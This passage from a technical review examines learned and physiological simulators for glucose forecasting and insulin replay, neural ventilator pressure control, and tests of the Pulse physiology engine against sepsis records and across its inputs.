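The next-reading forecasts were worst in the ranges that matter most for safety, below 70 and above 180 mg/dL. Ibrahim and colleagues found this in both groups when they sorted the errors of the plain network and of the one with both additions by true glucose. As with the 2008 UVA/Padova simulator, a pooled error figure hides the poor forecasts in the low range, where Manchester participants spent an average of only 3.1% of their time.

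The groups were small, and everyone received the same added doses regardless of their insulin sensitivity. The team changed the network's insulin-on-board input instead of simulating an injection with its own absorption. They did not test networks that predict all horizons at once, which they warn may avoid the build-up of errors that made the repeated reading the better forecast.

### Forecasters that see the future insulin plan

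Namazi and Shakeri tested a wider range of models, including transformers and other networks that do not forecast step by step. They trained them on records from four clinical trials of automated insulin delivery, with 643 participants in total. At 60 minutes, every trained model had a smaller error than the repeated reading in all four trials. In the trial of teenagers and adults on Control-IQ, the models' errors ranged from 22.0 to 24.4 mg/dL, against 27.9 for the repeated reading. The repeated reading therefore seems to have done better in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues because that study used small personal networks and step-by-step forecasts.

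The trouble with insulin also appeared in other networks. Namazi and Shakeri trained new copies of the models on simulated Control-IQ records, then tested them on pairs of episodes with the same virtual person, history and meals but different future insulin. In one set they multiplied the basal rate by factors from 0 to 4, and in the other they added boluses of up to three times the person's average. The simulator supplied the true response over four hours.

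When basal insulin changed, six of the seven models predicted that glucose would move in the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. One of the six was a simple statistical model with few parameters, so network size and architecture do not fully explain the error. For boluses, the same six models predicted the right direction in 48% to 86% of cases. The seventh, a linear model called DLinear, forecasts each input separately, so insulin cannot affect its glucose forecast.

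DLinear nevertheless gave the best early warnings of low glucose in two of the four clinical trials, when the researchers required at least 15 minutes' notice and allowed about two false alarms a day. A model that doesn't account for insulin can evidently still work well as an alarm.

The alarms also missed a larger share of lows soon after insulin doses. Averaged over all models and trials, they caught 67.6% of ordinary lows but only 49.5% of those that began within 30 minutes of a bolus. The gap was clearest in the two trials with children. It was uncertain for Control-IQ users aged 14 and over, whose test records contained only 32 post-bolus lows.

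Models that correctly predicted the direction of insulin's effect could still choose poor doses. Namazi and Shakeri had each model forecast the result of every insulin plan on a menu and pick one, then scored the choices on the simulator. The statistical model predicted the direction of a bolus's effect most accurately, at 86%, but chose the best bolus in 6% of episodes. The best neural network did so in 31%, and a single fixed choice, picked with hindsight, would have been right in 47.5%. The scores may have favored large doses because they covered only four hours and ignored insulin still active at that point, but the models still chose poorly when the researchers removed the largest doses from the menu.

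### Putting physiology back into the network

A penalty like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used is the lightest way to restore the missing knowledge. It can fail because it acts only during training, on single-step forecasts, and does not constrain the network when it runs on its own predictions. For example, in networks with masking and the penalty, a larger meal failed to raise the forecast far less often than in the plain networks, but it still happened in some cases. Strengthening the penalty improved the direction of the insulin response and reduced accuracy only slightly beyond the loss from adding the penalty.

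A stricter method builds the direction of insulin's effect into the network. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a design by Kushner and colleagues that separates insulin from the other inputs in the first layer and allows the insulin connections only to lower glucose. Extra insulin can then never raise a forecast, however long the network runs. The restriction does not set the size of the effect, so a network could still satisfy it with an effect close to zero.

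The hybrid model in *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* uses a network to vary the parameters of the UVA/Padova equations over time. Its glucose forecast fell shortly after a bolus and rose after a meal. With fixed parameters, the same equations reacted too strongly, and their forecasts fell to zero within three to four hours on basal insulin alone. The equations supplied the direction of the response and the network corrected its size, but the comparison covered only a handful of invented insulin and meal schedules, with no measured glucose to check the forecasts against.

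Other hybrids connect the equations to the network more loosely, by giving it their results as an extra input. In *PhysioSeq2Seq*, Tran, Mehta and colleagues (2026) start from a library of 300 virtual patients. For each forecast, they pick the one whose simulated glucose best matches the last three hours of real readings, run it forward, and pass its ten internal quantities, such as insulin in the blood and food in the gut, to an LSTM that forecasts the next four hours in one go. They trained it on 348 people and tested it on 74 others. At four hours, its forecasts were on average 10.62 mg/dL too low, compared with 24.51 for an LSTM that worked step by step, and its average absolute error was 39.28 mg/dL, 28.62 lower than that of the matched virtual patients alone.

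These are good long-range forecasts, but the virtual patient simulation assumes constant basal insulin and no further boluses or food, so the errors don't show what the model would predict for a different dose. Nothing constrains how the LSTM uses the ten quantities, either. If high insulin goes with high glucose in the training data, the network can still learn that association, even from an input that the physiological equations computed correctly.

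Tran and colleagues also describe 394 neural twins that Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues built with physiological equations inside the network. The twins' time in, above and below range was statistically equivalent to that of the real people. This is stronger evidence of realism than an accurate short-term forecast, but it covers only the treatment those people actually received.

### Replaying a day with a different dose

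Replay simulation estimates the effect of a treatment that a person did not have. A researcher fits a physiological model to one day of a person's glucose, insulin and food records, then simulates the same day with a different treatment. In *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, the modellers changed one participant's lunch, and the insulin for it, to 50% and 150% of the original. More insulin or less food gave lower glucose, and the differences had almost vanished after dinner. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* uses replay to judge correction boluses that LSTM forecasters had suggested.

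The equations guarantee the direction of the insulin effect here, but its size depends on the fit, which can be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a person starts at 140 mg/dL, a meal would raise glucose by 200, and five units of insulin lower it by 30 each. Glucose ends at 190. A model that puts the meal's effect at 150 and the insulin's at 20 per unit also ends at 190, so its error doesn't show in the final value. In a replay of the day with half a unit more insulin, the model gives 180 and the true answer is 175. With ten units in total, the model gives a harmless 90, but the true answer is 40, a dangerous low. The shape of the glucose curve helps separate the two effects, but only partly, because food and insulin both act over hours and overlap.

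Villa Tamayo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Adaptation of Insulin Therapy Profiles in Type 1 Diabetes*, examined which model parameters researchers can estimate from real data. Several were identifiable in theory, but in practice researchers could consistently estimate only a few, such as insulin sensitivity and the person's usual glucose level, and the accuracy depended on data quality. It is encouraging that insulin sensitivity is among them, since the effect of a changed dose depends on it most.

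How much a replay can change the dose and remain valid depends on the method. The first replay method kept the physiological model at its average settings and added a correction signal to make up the difference between the model's output and the real readings. That signal stays fixed when the dose changes, so any error in the model's insulin sensitivity for that person carries over into the replay. Vettoretti tested such a method in a doctoral thesis at Padova and found it valid only for small adjustments to basal insulin.

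Later methods fit the model's parameters to each person. Cappon, Vettoretti and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, *ReplayBG*, on 100 virtual people from the UVA/Padova simulator, in five scenarios with altered insulin or carbohydrates. Its replays closely matched the simulator's results and outperformed an earlier method in almost every scenario. But ReplayBG's equations are a simplified version of the simulator's, so the test could not reveal errors that the two share. The result shows that personal fitting extends the range of doses for which replays are valid, but it does not establish where that range ends for a real person, who also has unlogged snacks, stress and exercise.

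ReplayBG also assumes that the person has had no food or insulin for at least four hours before the record begins. If this is false, the fit distorts the parameters to compensate. Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues dropped this assumption in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (2025). They simulated 5,000 days with known parameters and trained a neural network to infer from a glucose trace the parameters and starting state that could have produced it. Because the equations generate its training data, the network never learns insulin's effect from confounded records. It returns a range of plausible values in about three seconds, whereas ReplayBG took about 46 minutes.

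They compared the two methods on 50 simulated people, first on the day used for fitting and then under new conditions.

| Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Fitted day | Next day | Altered meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayBG | 8.31 | 20.76 | 17.83 |
| Simulation-based inference | 15.12 | 16.09 | 15.56 |

ReplayBG reproduced the fitted day much better than simulation-based inference but did worse on everything else, so a close fit was again a poor guide to which model to trust. However, the errors varied widely from person to person, and the gap for altered meals was small. The two methods differed more in their stated uncertainty. A 95% range should contain the true parameter value about 95% of the time. The ranges from simulation-based inference did so 96.5% of the time, but ReplayBG's did so only 23.25% of the time. A dosing tool built on ReplayBG's ranges would greatly underestimate the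 uncertainty in these values.

The comparison favours the new method because the test days came from the same equations and the same spread of parameters as its training data. Hoang and colleagues never changed the insulin dose, and they trained the network on a single fixed schedule of meals and insulin. They plan to train on more varied schedules.

Nobody can live the same day twice, so the best available check in people is a crossover trial, in which each participant tries two treatments. Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024), used a trial of two automated insulin delivery systems, one hybrid and one fully closed-loop. They fitted a replay model to each participant's data under one system, simulated the other system with that model, and compared the result with what happened when the participant used that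 other system. This gave 64 pairs of participant and system.

Replay predicted 84.89% time in range for the hybrid system, where the real figure was 84.31%, and 76.58% for the fully closed loop, where it was 77.41%. Each prediction was within one percentage point and the real systems differed by about seven, so replay would have ranked them correctly. Time above range also passed the team's equivalence test. Time below range failed, so the data could not rule out a clinically important gap, though this doesn't prove there was one. An index that gives more weight to deeper lows did pass. These results are good evidence for using replay to compare controllers on time in range, but much weaker evidence for using it to show that a more aggressive controller won't cause more hypoglycaemia.

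## Learned lung simulators for controlling a ventilator

A neural network trained on insulin records learns misleading patterns because people choose each dose in response to their glucose. Engineers modeling a ventilator can avoid much of this problem by connecting the ventilator to an artificial lung, opening its valves however they like and recording what happens. A group at Google and Princeton did this in 2021. They trained a simulator on the recordings, then trained a controller in the simulator. On the artificial lung, this controller followed the target pressure better than the standard method did. Unlike a patient, though, an artificial lung never tries to breathe, which is the most important of several differences between them.

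### Following a curve and choosing the settings

Controlling a ventilator involves two tasks on very different timescales. Within each breath, the machine has to make airway pressure follow a curve that rises quickly to a peak, holds there, and falls back to the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP). A model for this task only has to predict pressure a few hundredths of a second ahead.

Over hours, a clinician or a program has to choose the curve itself and the other settings, including the tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), the number of breaths a minute, the fraction of oxygen and the PEEP. A model for this task has to predict blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and strain on the lungs over half an hour or more. Even a simulator that is excellent for following the curve can't do this, because it doesn't model the blood.

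### PID control of a breath

Most ventilators follow the curve with PID control, where the error is the target pressure minus the measured pressure:

valve opening = P × error + I × sum of past errors + D × change in the error

A large P opens the valve hard as soon as pressure is below target. Pressure then rises fast but tends to oscillate around the target (ringing). A large I holds pressure steady but lets it rise slowly. The best balance depends on the lung's resistance (the pressure needed to push air through the airways at a given rate) and its compliance (the volume it gains for each unit of pressure). In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) searched for the best P, I and D on six artificial lungs. The best P ranged from 5 to 10 and the best I from 0.2 to 10, while the best D was always zero. Clinicians therefore have to keep retuning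 the machine as patients change.

### Learning a test lung by disturbing a safe controller

Suo and colleagues used an open-source ventilator and a commercial test lung called QuickLung. The lung has three compliance settings and three resistance settings, which give nine combinations from the international standard for such equipment. They built a rack of ten ventilators with lungs attached and modelled six of the nine combinations.

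The physics of air flowing into an elastic bag is well understood, but simple equations for it assume that pressure changes instantly throughout the tubing and that air flows smoothly. Suo and colleagues cite a comparison in which physics-based models had errors about ten times as large as those of a learned model. The case for a learned simulator is stronger here than for glucose because the engineers could run as many experiments as they needed.

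Opening the valves entirely at random might have burst the test lung, so for each lung setting they started from a PID controller that they knew to be safe and added random disturbances. In a quarter of the breaths, they opened the valve further at the start and let the extra opening fade to zero. In the rest, they added a triangular bump partway through, which raised or lowered the opening and then returned it to normal. For one lung, the extra opening at the start was 75 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 100 and faded over 1 to 1.5 seconds.

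The group then trained a neural network to predict the next pressure from the last five to ten pressures and valve openings, which cover at most about a third of a second. Each lung setting had its own simulator, with a separate network for the start of the breath, when pressure changes fastest. The simulators covered only breathing in, and a fixed rule controlled breathing out. The group treated each breath as independent because the lung had nearly returned to its resting state by the end of the previous one.

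### The open-loop distance

Suo and colleagues measured each simulator by its open-loop distance from the real lung. They took a sequence of valve openings that they had recorded on the lung, fed exactly the same sequence to the simulator, and added up the differences in pressure:

distance = average over valve sequences u from D of Σ |lung pressure at t − simulated pressure at t|

The simulator takes its own earlier predictions as input, so its errors can accumulate, as they did when Ibrahim and colleagues ran glucose networks forward for two hours. "Open-loop" means that no controller reacts to the simulated pressure. A controller that did would correct some of the simulator's mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.

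The average error at each step was below 1 cmH2O (centimetres of water, the usual unit of airway pressure) on the 20% of recordings that the group held back. The peak targets in their experiments ranged from 10 to 35 cmH2O.

| Airway resistance (cmH2O per litre per second) | Error at compliance 10 mL/cmH2O | Error at compliance 20 | Error at compliance 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
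| 20 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 50 | not modelled | not modelled | not modelled |

The missing row contains the narrowest airways and the slowest lung, for which treating each breath as a fresh start works worst. Resistance times compliance gives the time a lung takes to release about 63% of its extra air. When both are 50, this is 2.5 seconds, and a whole breath in these experiments lasted about three seconds. Some of that extra air would still be in the lung when the next breath began, as happens in people with severe airway obstruction.

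### A correction to PID, tested on the real lung

The group's controller adds a neural network's correction to the output of a PID controller, and a penalty during training limits the correction. Because the simulator is also a neural network, the group could train the controller network by calculating directly how a small change in the controller network's parameters would change the simulated error. Training took about 100 simulated breaths, compared with tens of thousands for two popular reinforcement learning methods that reached similar scores.

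Limiting the correction kept the controller from exploiting the simulator's errors. Suo and colleagues found that the controller with the limited correction did significantly better than the one that scored best in simulation. This is direct evidence that policies trained in a simulator learn to exploit its errors, even when the simulator is accurate to within 1 cmH2O.

They then ran the controllers on the physical lung. The baseline was the best PID controller found in 2,400 test runs on the same lung for each lung setting, which made the comparison demanding for the learned method. Suo and Hazan (2022), in a summary also titled *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, report that learned controllers specialised in one lung setting deviated up to 22% less from the target curve than the baseline. When one controller had to handle several settings, the learned one deviated up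 to 32% less than the best single PID controller.

This is a stronger test than those in most of the glucose studies, which used only simulators or old records. It shows that a controller trained only in a learned simulator can work on the physical system that the simulator imitates. But the test used the same lung settings as the training, so the 32% measures how well one controller handles those settings, not how it would handle an unfamiliar lung.

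### What recordings near a safe controller leave out

The open-loop distance is an average over the valve sequences in D, and D contains only a safe PID controller's sequences with modest disturbances. Suo and colleagues chose this because the system behaves chaotically in extreme cases and they only needed accuracy where a sensible controller would go. In one lung's training data, the valve openings varied widely but the resulting pressures stayed in a much narrower safe range. The software also aborted any run in which pressure or volume passed a threshold. The recordings therefore contain little or no data from the states where a wrong prediction would do the most harm, such as an over-inflated lung or a pressure far above target. Held-back recordings cannot reveal this gap because they come from the same experiments.

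Recordings can also reveal which PID controller produced them. In 2021 Google ran a public contest on recordings from the same kind of experiment. Teams received about 75,000 breaths for training and had to predict the pressure in 50,000 others from the valve openings and the lung's settings. *Winning the Kaggle Google Brain — Ventilator Pressure Prediction* (Vandewiele, 2021) describes how the winning team recovered about 66% of the pressures without modelling the lung. They worked out which PID controller had produced each breath and solved its formula for the pressure, a method that only two of the 2,650 teams found. For example, if a controller with only a P term of 2 has a target of 30 and opens the valve to 20, the error must be 10 and the pressure must be 20. The team also removed some of the random disturbances, which were triangular bumps with an easily recognised constant slope.

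A network can infer pressure from the valve opening here because a controller chose the opening by looking at the measured pressure, just as a network can infer glucose from an insulin dose that a person or device chose by looking at the measured glucose. A model that relies on this link can have almost no error on the contest's test breaths, but it will fail as soon as a different controller operates the valve. The open-loop test may slightly overstate accuracy for the same reason, since it replays valve openings that a PID controller computed partly from the true pressure. The run on the physical lung avoids this problem because the new controller chose the openings itself.

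### What a test lung lacks

QuickLung behaves like a fully sedated patient. Many patients in intensive care breathe to some extent, and their effort changes what a given airway pressure does. At the end of a breath in, once air has stopped flowing:

volume of the breath = compliance × (airway pressure above PEEP + pull of the breathing muscles)

At a compliance of 20 mL/cmH2O and an airway pressure 15 cmH2O above PEEP, a relaxed patient receives 300 mL. If the patient's muscles pull with a further 10 cmH2O, the same airway pressure delivers 500 mL. The controller would have followed its pressure curve perfectly in both cases. Tracking error, the measure on which the learned controller beat PID, is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a breath that the patient helps to take.

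The patient's effort also changes the signal that the controller reads. When a patient breathes in, airway pressure drops for a reason missing from the network's inputs, and the controller opens the valve further. When the patient and the machine fall out of step (patient-ventilator asynchrony), the patient may push out while the machine pushes in. A cough does this briefly and forcefully. According to *The Lock Generative Adversarial Network for Medical Waveform Anomaly Detection* (2025), the disturbed signals can, at worst, lead a ventilator's automatic control to raise pressure far beyond safe limits and injure the lung. Suo and Hazan list spontaneous breathing and coughing among the remaining problems.

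Leaks cause a different error. If air escapes around the breathing tube, the controller can hold the pressure by adding flow, but a model that infers volume from the valve will include the lost air in the inhaled volume. The problem is worse with a mask, where pressure in the mask is hard to distinguish from pressure in the lungs.

A real lung also changes with disease and treatment, and nobody can read its resistance and compliance directly. In the 2021 work, a user entered both values and software picked the right simulator. The single controller trained across several settings avoids this step, but only for changes within the range of those settings.

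### Pressure control since 2021

Later research on following the curve has mostly continued to assume a sedated patient. *Ventilator pressure prediction using recurrent neural network* (2024) builds on the Google and Princeton work with another learned simulator and models a patient under anaesthesia. *VENTILA2* (2026) uses fuzzy rules instead of a learned model, and its developers have evaluated it only on simulated healthy and diseased lungs.

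Controllers can also improve on PID without learning from data. *Improving mechanical ventilation for patient care through repetitive control* (Reinders, Verkade and colleagues, 2020) corrects each breath using the error in earlier ones, which is possible because a sedated patient's breaths are nearly identical. The method followed the curve better than existing control in a laboratory set-up covering a variety of simulated patients. It needs no simulator of the patient, but its dependence on regular breathing is even more explicit than the neural controller's.

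Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) modelled the patient's effort with equations in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*. In their mechanistic simulator, carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood drive the patient's breathing, and the patient can fall out of step with the ventilator. They intend it for testing software that weans patients off a ventilator by gradually lowering the support pressure.

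Hennigs and colleagues fitted the model to airflow and exhaled carbon dioxide from four ventilated patients, then froze the parameters and predicted a later stretch of the same recordings. They report consistent agreement in all four. The most informative patient is one whose PEEP changed during the later stretch, because the model had to predict the response to a changed setting. Four patients are very few, and the evidence on breathing effort is more indirect. For asynchrony, they compared the model with published figures and found differences below 5%. They have not finished verifying the code, and they state that all the validation results depend on the code being correct. They judge the model good enough for preclinical tests of medium-low risk.

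### Planning settings with a learned copy of a simulator

Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024) work on the slower task in *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*. Their program chooses six settings, including the oxygen fraction, PEEP and breathing rate, every 30 minutes for 48 hours. The patients are 100 adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, simulated in Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology.

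The program uses model predictive control and randomly generates candidate plans for the next two hours. Pulse took 156 seconds to simulate a single step, so the program could compare only 32 plans at a time. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate Pulse. The network compresses 27 measurements of the patient into six numbers and predicts how those six change under a given setting. It took about two seconds, and the program could compare 1,024 plans.

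Their training data differ from those of Suo and colleagues. Because the patients were simulated, the team could choose every setting at random across the full allowed range, for 19,000 steps in all. Random settings do not depend on the patient's condition, which removes the confounding, and they produce states that no clinician would permit. At those extremes, however, the network learns how Pulse behaves, which may differ from how a person would respond.

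The table shows how much of the 48 hours each measure spent in its healthy range. The ARDSnet protocol is a set of rules and tables based on clinical trials.

| How the settings were chosen | Tidal volume | Blood acidity (pH) | Heart rate | Plateau pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 19% | 55% | 100% |
| ARDSnet protocol | 89% | 89% | 82% | 100% |
| Planning with Pulse | 87% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
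| Planning with the network, best plan | 84% | 84% | 79% | 100% |
| Planning with the network, weighted mix of plans | 86% | 87% | 78% | 100% |

The learned model came close to Pulse as a planning tool, and neither clearly beat the protocol. Ward and colleagues correctly stress that the program found its strategies without being given any clinical rules, but its scoring function specified which ranges were healthy. The test was also easier than it looks, because the training data came from the same 100 patients. Plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in and a main concern in preventing injury, cannot distinguish the methods. Even random settings always kept it in range, probably because the random policy could not choose an inspiratory pressure above 30 cmH2O, the limit of the healthy range.

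Newer systems choose ventilator settings in different ways, but the evidence for them still comes mainly from simulated patients. In Hao, Shi and colleagues' *VentAgent* (2026), several language-model agents propose settings and another settles their disagreements. It outperformed reinforcement learning and PID on 20 types of simulated patient, again in the Pulse simulator. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns a policy from hospital records and tests it on digital twins.

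### A trial of 1,201 patients, and what it tested

Hospitals already use automated control of ventilator settings, and a large randomised trial has tested one version, INTELLiVENT-ASV, from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. It takes over most settings once the clinician has entered the patient's sex and height and chosen a condition, such as ARDS or brain injury. The condition sets target ranges for oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. The clinician can adjust these ranges.

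*Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* describes the two controllers in IntelliVent-ASV. The ventilation controller changes inspiratory pressure and breathing rate to keep carbon dioxide in range, and the oxygenation controller changes the oxygen fraction and PEEP to keep oxygen saturation in range. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*, the settings come from two formulas and a published table. Otis's formula finds the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work, Mead's formula helps keep the pressure on the lungs low, and the table pairs oxygen fractions with PEEP levels.

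Sinnige and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, compared this system with conventional ventilation under a protocol in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. They enrolled adults who had started ventilation within the past hour and would probably need it for at least a day. Of 1,514 patients randomised, they analysed 1,201. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* (2026), a review of the trial, the researchers excluded the rest because they had not obtained written consent, which the design allowed them to seek after treatment began.

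The main outcome was ventilator-free days, meaning how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator, with zero for anyone who died. The median was 16.7 days with the automated system and 16.3 with conventional care, a difference that was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). Mortality at 28 days was 37.2% with the automated system and 36.5% with conventional care. Fewer patients in the automated group had severely low blood oxygen (16.0% against 21.1%) or needed rescue treatments such as being turned face down (14.4% against 20.3%), but neither difference remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

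In the 13% of patients with enough data, the automated system also kept pressure, volume and gas levels in better ranges. However, the system did not increase days off the ventilator, which is a reason for caution about the simulator studies, since they report only measures like pressure, volume and gas levels. The control group received careful care under a strict protocol. The Bottom Line suggests that the system might compare more favourably in hospitals with fewer staff, but the trial did not test this.

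The result is reasonable evidence that this system, supervised by clinicians, does about as well as good manual care. It does not carry over to a controller built on a learned lung model. INTELLiVENT-ASV reacts to measurements through fixed formulas and tables, so the trial did not test whether a neural network's predictions hold for an unusual patient. The trial also excluded many of the patients on whom such a network would be most likely to fail. Its protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), lists among the exclusions people with a body mass index above 40, stiff lungs from earlier disease, recent removal of part of a lung, neuromuscular disease or unreliable oximeter readings.

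## Checking the Pulse physiology engine against patient records and across its inputs

Ward et al. and Hao et al. both tested their ventilator programs on patients simulated in Pulse, so their results depend on how well Pulse imitates a patient. One group compared Pulse with hospital records of people with sepsis and found several outputs that cannot be right. Another ran Pulse 1,280 times with different settings, without patient data, to find where it crashes, never settles or returns impossible values.

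### What Pulse computes

The software company Kitware maintains Pulse, an open-source mechanistic simulator of the whole adult body. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Pulse models the circulation and the lungs as electrical circuits, with blood vessels as resistors and elastic chambers as capacitors, and solves the equations every 0.02 seconds. Other modules cover the kidneys, hormones and drugs. All the modules share one state, so a ventilator setting can affect the heart as well as the blood gases.

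A Pulse user enters the patient's sex, age, size and starting vital signs, then adds diseases. For ARDS, a single number from 0 to 1 sets the severity in each lung. At 0.95, Pulse multiplies the resistance deep in the lung by about 22, and cuts compliance to 45% of normal and the surface through which oxygen reaches the blood to 7.5%. The user cannot adjust these effects separately within the ARDS setting.

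Pulse appeals to researchers because a program can try any setting on the same simulated patient, which avoids the confounding in hospital records. However, every error in Pulse becomes an error in the evidence. Pulse's maintainers write in their documentation that it is "not necessarily for high fidelity predictive purposes" and that they have not done a formal sensitivity analysis. Earlier checks mostly compared its outputs with published values and expert opinion.

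### Why records can refute a simulator but not confirm it

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) tested Pulse against patient records in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. They use "digital twin" for any simulation that predicts how a process responds to interventions. They define a twin as correct if, for every starting condition and sequence of treatments, its distribution of outcomes matches the one real patients would have if they all received that sequence. A correct twin does not have to predict each individual's outcome.

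Records cannot establish this because of confounding, the same problem that caused errors in the glucose networks. Doctors may, for example, give extra fluid to patients who look ill in ways that nobody writes down. Cornish and colleagues restate a basic theorem of causal inference, that even infinitely many records cannot settle the question if some patients did not receive the treatment.

Researchers can close the gap only with an assumption from outside the data, usually that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A randomised trial makes this true by design, but it rarely holds in intensive care.

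Refuting a simulator takes much less. Suppose an outcome can only lie between 0 and 100. Of all the patients, 60% received a treatment, and their average outcome was 40. If everyone had received it, the average would have been:

average if all treated = 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (average the untreated would have had)

The last term is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 100. The average if everyone were treated therefore lies between 24 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 and 24 + 0.4 × 100 = 64. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Their width, here 40 points, is the untreated share times the range of the outcome.

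A simulator that predicts 70 is wrong, whatever the doctors knew, because the untreated patients would have had to average an impossible 115 if treated. A prediction of 50 is consistent with the records but not confirmed by them, since it is right only if the untreated patients would have averaged 65 with treatment. Even a prediction of 40, which matches the treated patients exactly, is right only if the untreated patients would also have averaged 40.

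### Bounds for treatment that lasts several hours

The bounds widen quickly when treatment is a sequence of decisions, because few patients follow any particular sequence to the end. Suppose 100 patients arrive with low blood pressure, and we want to know what would happen if all of them received fluids in both of the first two hours. Eighty receive fluids in the first hour. Doctors stop fluids for the 50 whose pressure recovers and give them again to 27 of the other 30. Only those 27 follow the whole plan, so the bounds cover 73% of the possible range.

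Cornish and colleagues found tighter bounds for more specific questions, such as what this plan would do for patients whose pressure is still low after the first hour of fluids. The calculation excludes the 50 patients who recovered, since the records show that they do not belong to this group. It must include the 20 who never started, because nobody knows how they would have responded. Of the remaining 50 patients, 27 followed the plan, and the bounds now cover 46% of the range. The researchers proved that no method can tighten these bounds without further assumptions.

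### The sepsis study

The test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It tracked 11,677 patients with sepsis, an infection that is damaging the organs, hour by hour for the first four hours. The treatments were intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each had five dose levels, giving 25 possible combinations every hour.

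The team used 5% of the patients to choose which subgroups and treatment sequences to test, and kept the rest for the tests. They started simulated patients from real patients' data, gave them the chosen sequences of doses, and checked whether Pulse's average fell below the lower bound or above the upper one. They simulated 26,115 courses and tested 1,442 hypotheses. They rejected a hypothesis only when sampling error could not explain the gap, and corrected for the number of tests to keep the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%.

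They rejected 85 hypotheses. The last column of the table lists the outputs whose starting values users could set in the version of Pulse they tested.

| Output | Rejections | Could a user set the starting value? |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | No |
| Sodium | 21 | No |
| Potassium | 13 | No |
| Skin temperature | 10 | No |
| Calcium | 5 | No |
| Glucose | 5 | No |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 3 | No |
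| Bicarbonate | 2 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | Yes |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, diastolic pressure | 0 | Yes |
| Mean pressure, arterial oxygen, arterial pH | 0 | No |

Pulse's chloride and skin temperature were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose consistently too high. All but two of the rejections concern outputs that Pulse starts at a default value regardless of the patient's actual value, so some of the failures may come from a wrong starting point rather than a wrong response to fluids. Pulse is incorrect either way by the definition above, but if the starting point is the cause, letting users enter a patient's sodium would fix much of the problem.

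The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the bounds are wide wherever few patients received a given sequence of treatments, and wide bounds reject few hypotheses. The team also moved every value outside the 20th to 80th percentile range of the records to the nearer limit, so an error confined to the extremes, such as a collapse in blood pressure, could go unnoticed. A less conservative statistical method raised the number of rejections from 85 to 281, including some for arterial oxygen and mean blood pressure. Manski's original bounds, which ignore how patients fare during treatment, rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses.

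Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. In two bicarbonate examples, the bounds refuted Pulse only in the one where its average was closer to the recorded average. This can happen because the bounds are narrow where most comparable patients received the treatment, so even a small gap there is enough to refute the simulator.

The main limitation of this study for ventilator research is that it tested how Pulse responds to fluids and vasopressors, not to changes in ventilator settings. Cornish and colleagues also warn that their conclusions hold only for patients like those in the records.

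### One input at a time, 1,280 runs

Patient records contain little data on settings that clinicians seldom choose, but researchers can run a simulator at those settings. In October 2026, Nanini and colleagues, intensive-care researchers in Montreal and Nancy, released what they call a reliability atlas of Pulse. They hope to train models on simulated children with ARDS, and first needed to know where the adult version becomes unreliable.

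They varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, breathing rate, tidal volume, oxygen fraction and PEEP. Trying four values of each in every combination would take more than 16,000 runs for one type of patient, so they used a method devised by Max Morris that needs fewer. Each path through the inputs starts from a random combination and changes the seven inputs one at a time, each by two-thirds of its range, which takes eight runs. Consecutive runs differ in only one input, so the change in output measures that input's effect. For example, if arterial oxygen rises by 200 mmHg when the oxygen fraction moves by two-thirds of its range, the effect is 300 mmHg for the full range. Averaging the size of the effect over many paths gives the input's influence. If the effect differs greatly between paths, the input acts non-linearly or its effect depends on the other inputs,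 but the method cannot separate the two.

The 20 paths made up 160 runs, which the team repeated for healthy lungs and three severities of ARDS in both a male and a female body, for 1,280 runs in all. The ventilator settled for the first two minutes of each run, and the team recorded the next two. They averaged six outputs over the last minute and checked every run for four kinds of failure.

| Flag | When it applies | Runs |
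|---|---|---|
| Clamped | Pulse does not accept a starting value as given | 0 |
| Diverged | The solver fails and leaves no usable output | 20 |
| Implausible | An average lies outside fixed limits, such as arterial oxygen above 600 mmHg | 126 |
| Not steady | An output drifts, varies by more than 5%, or sits frozen at a limit | 530 |

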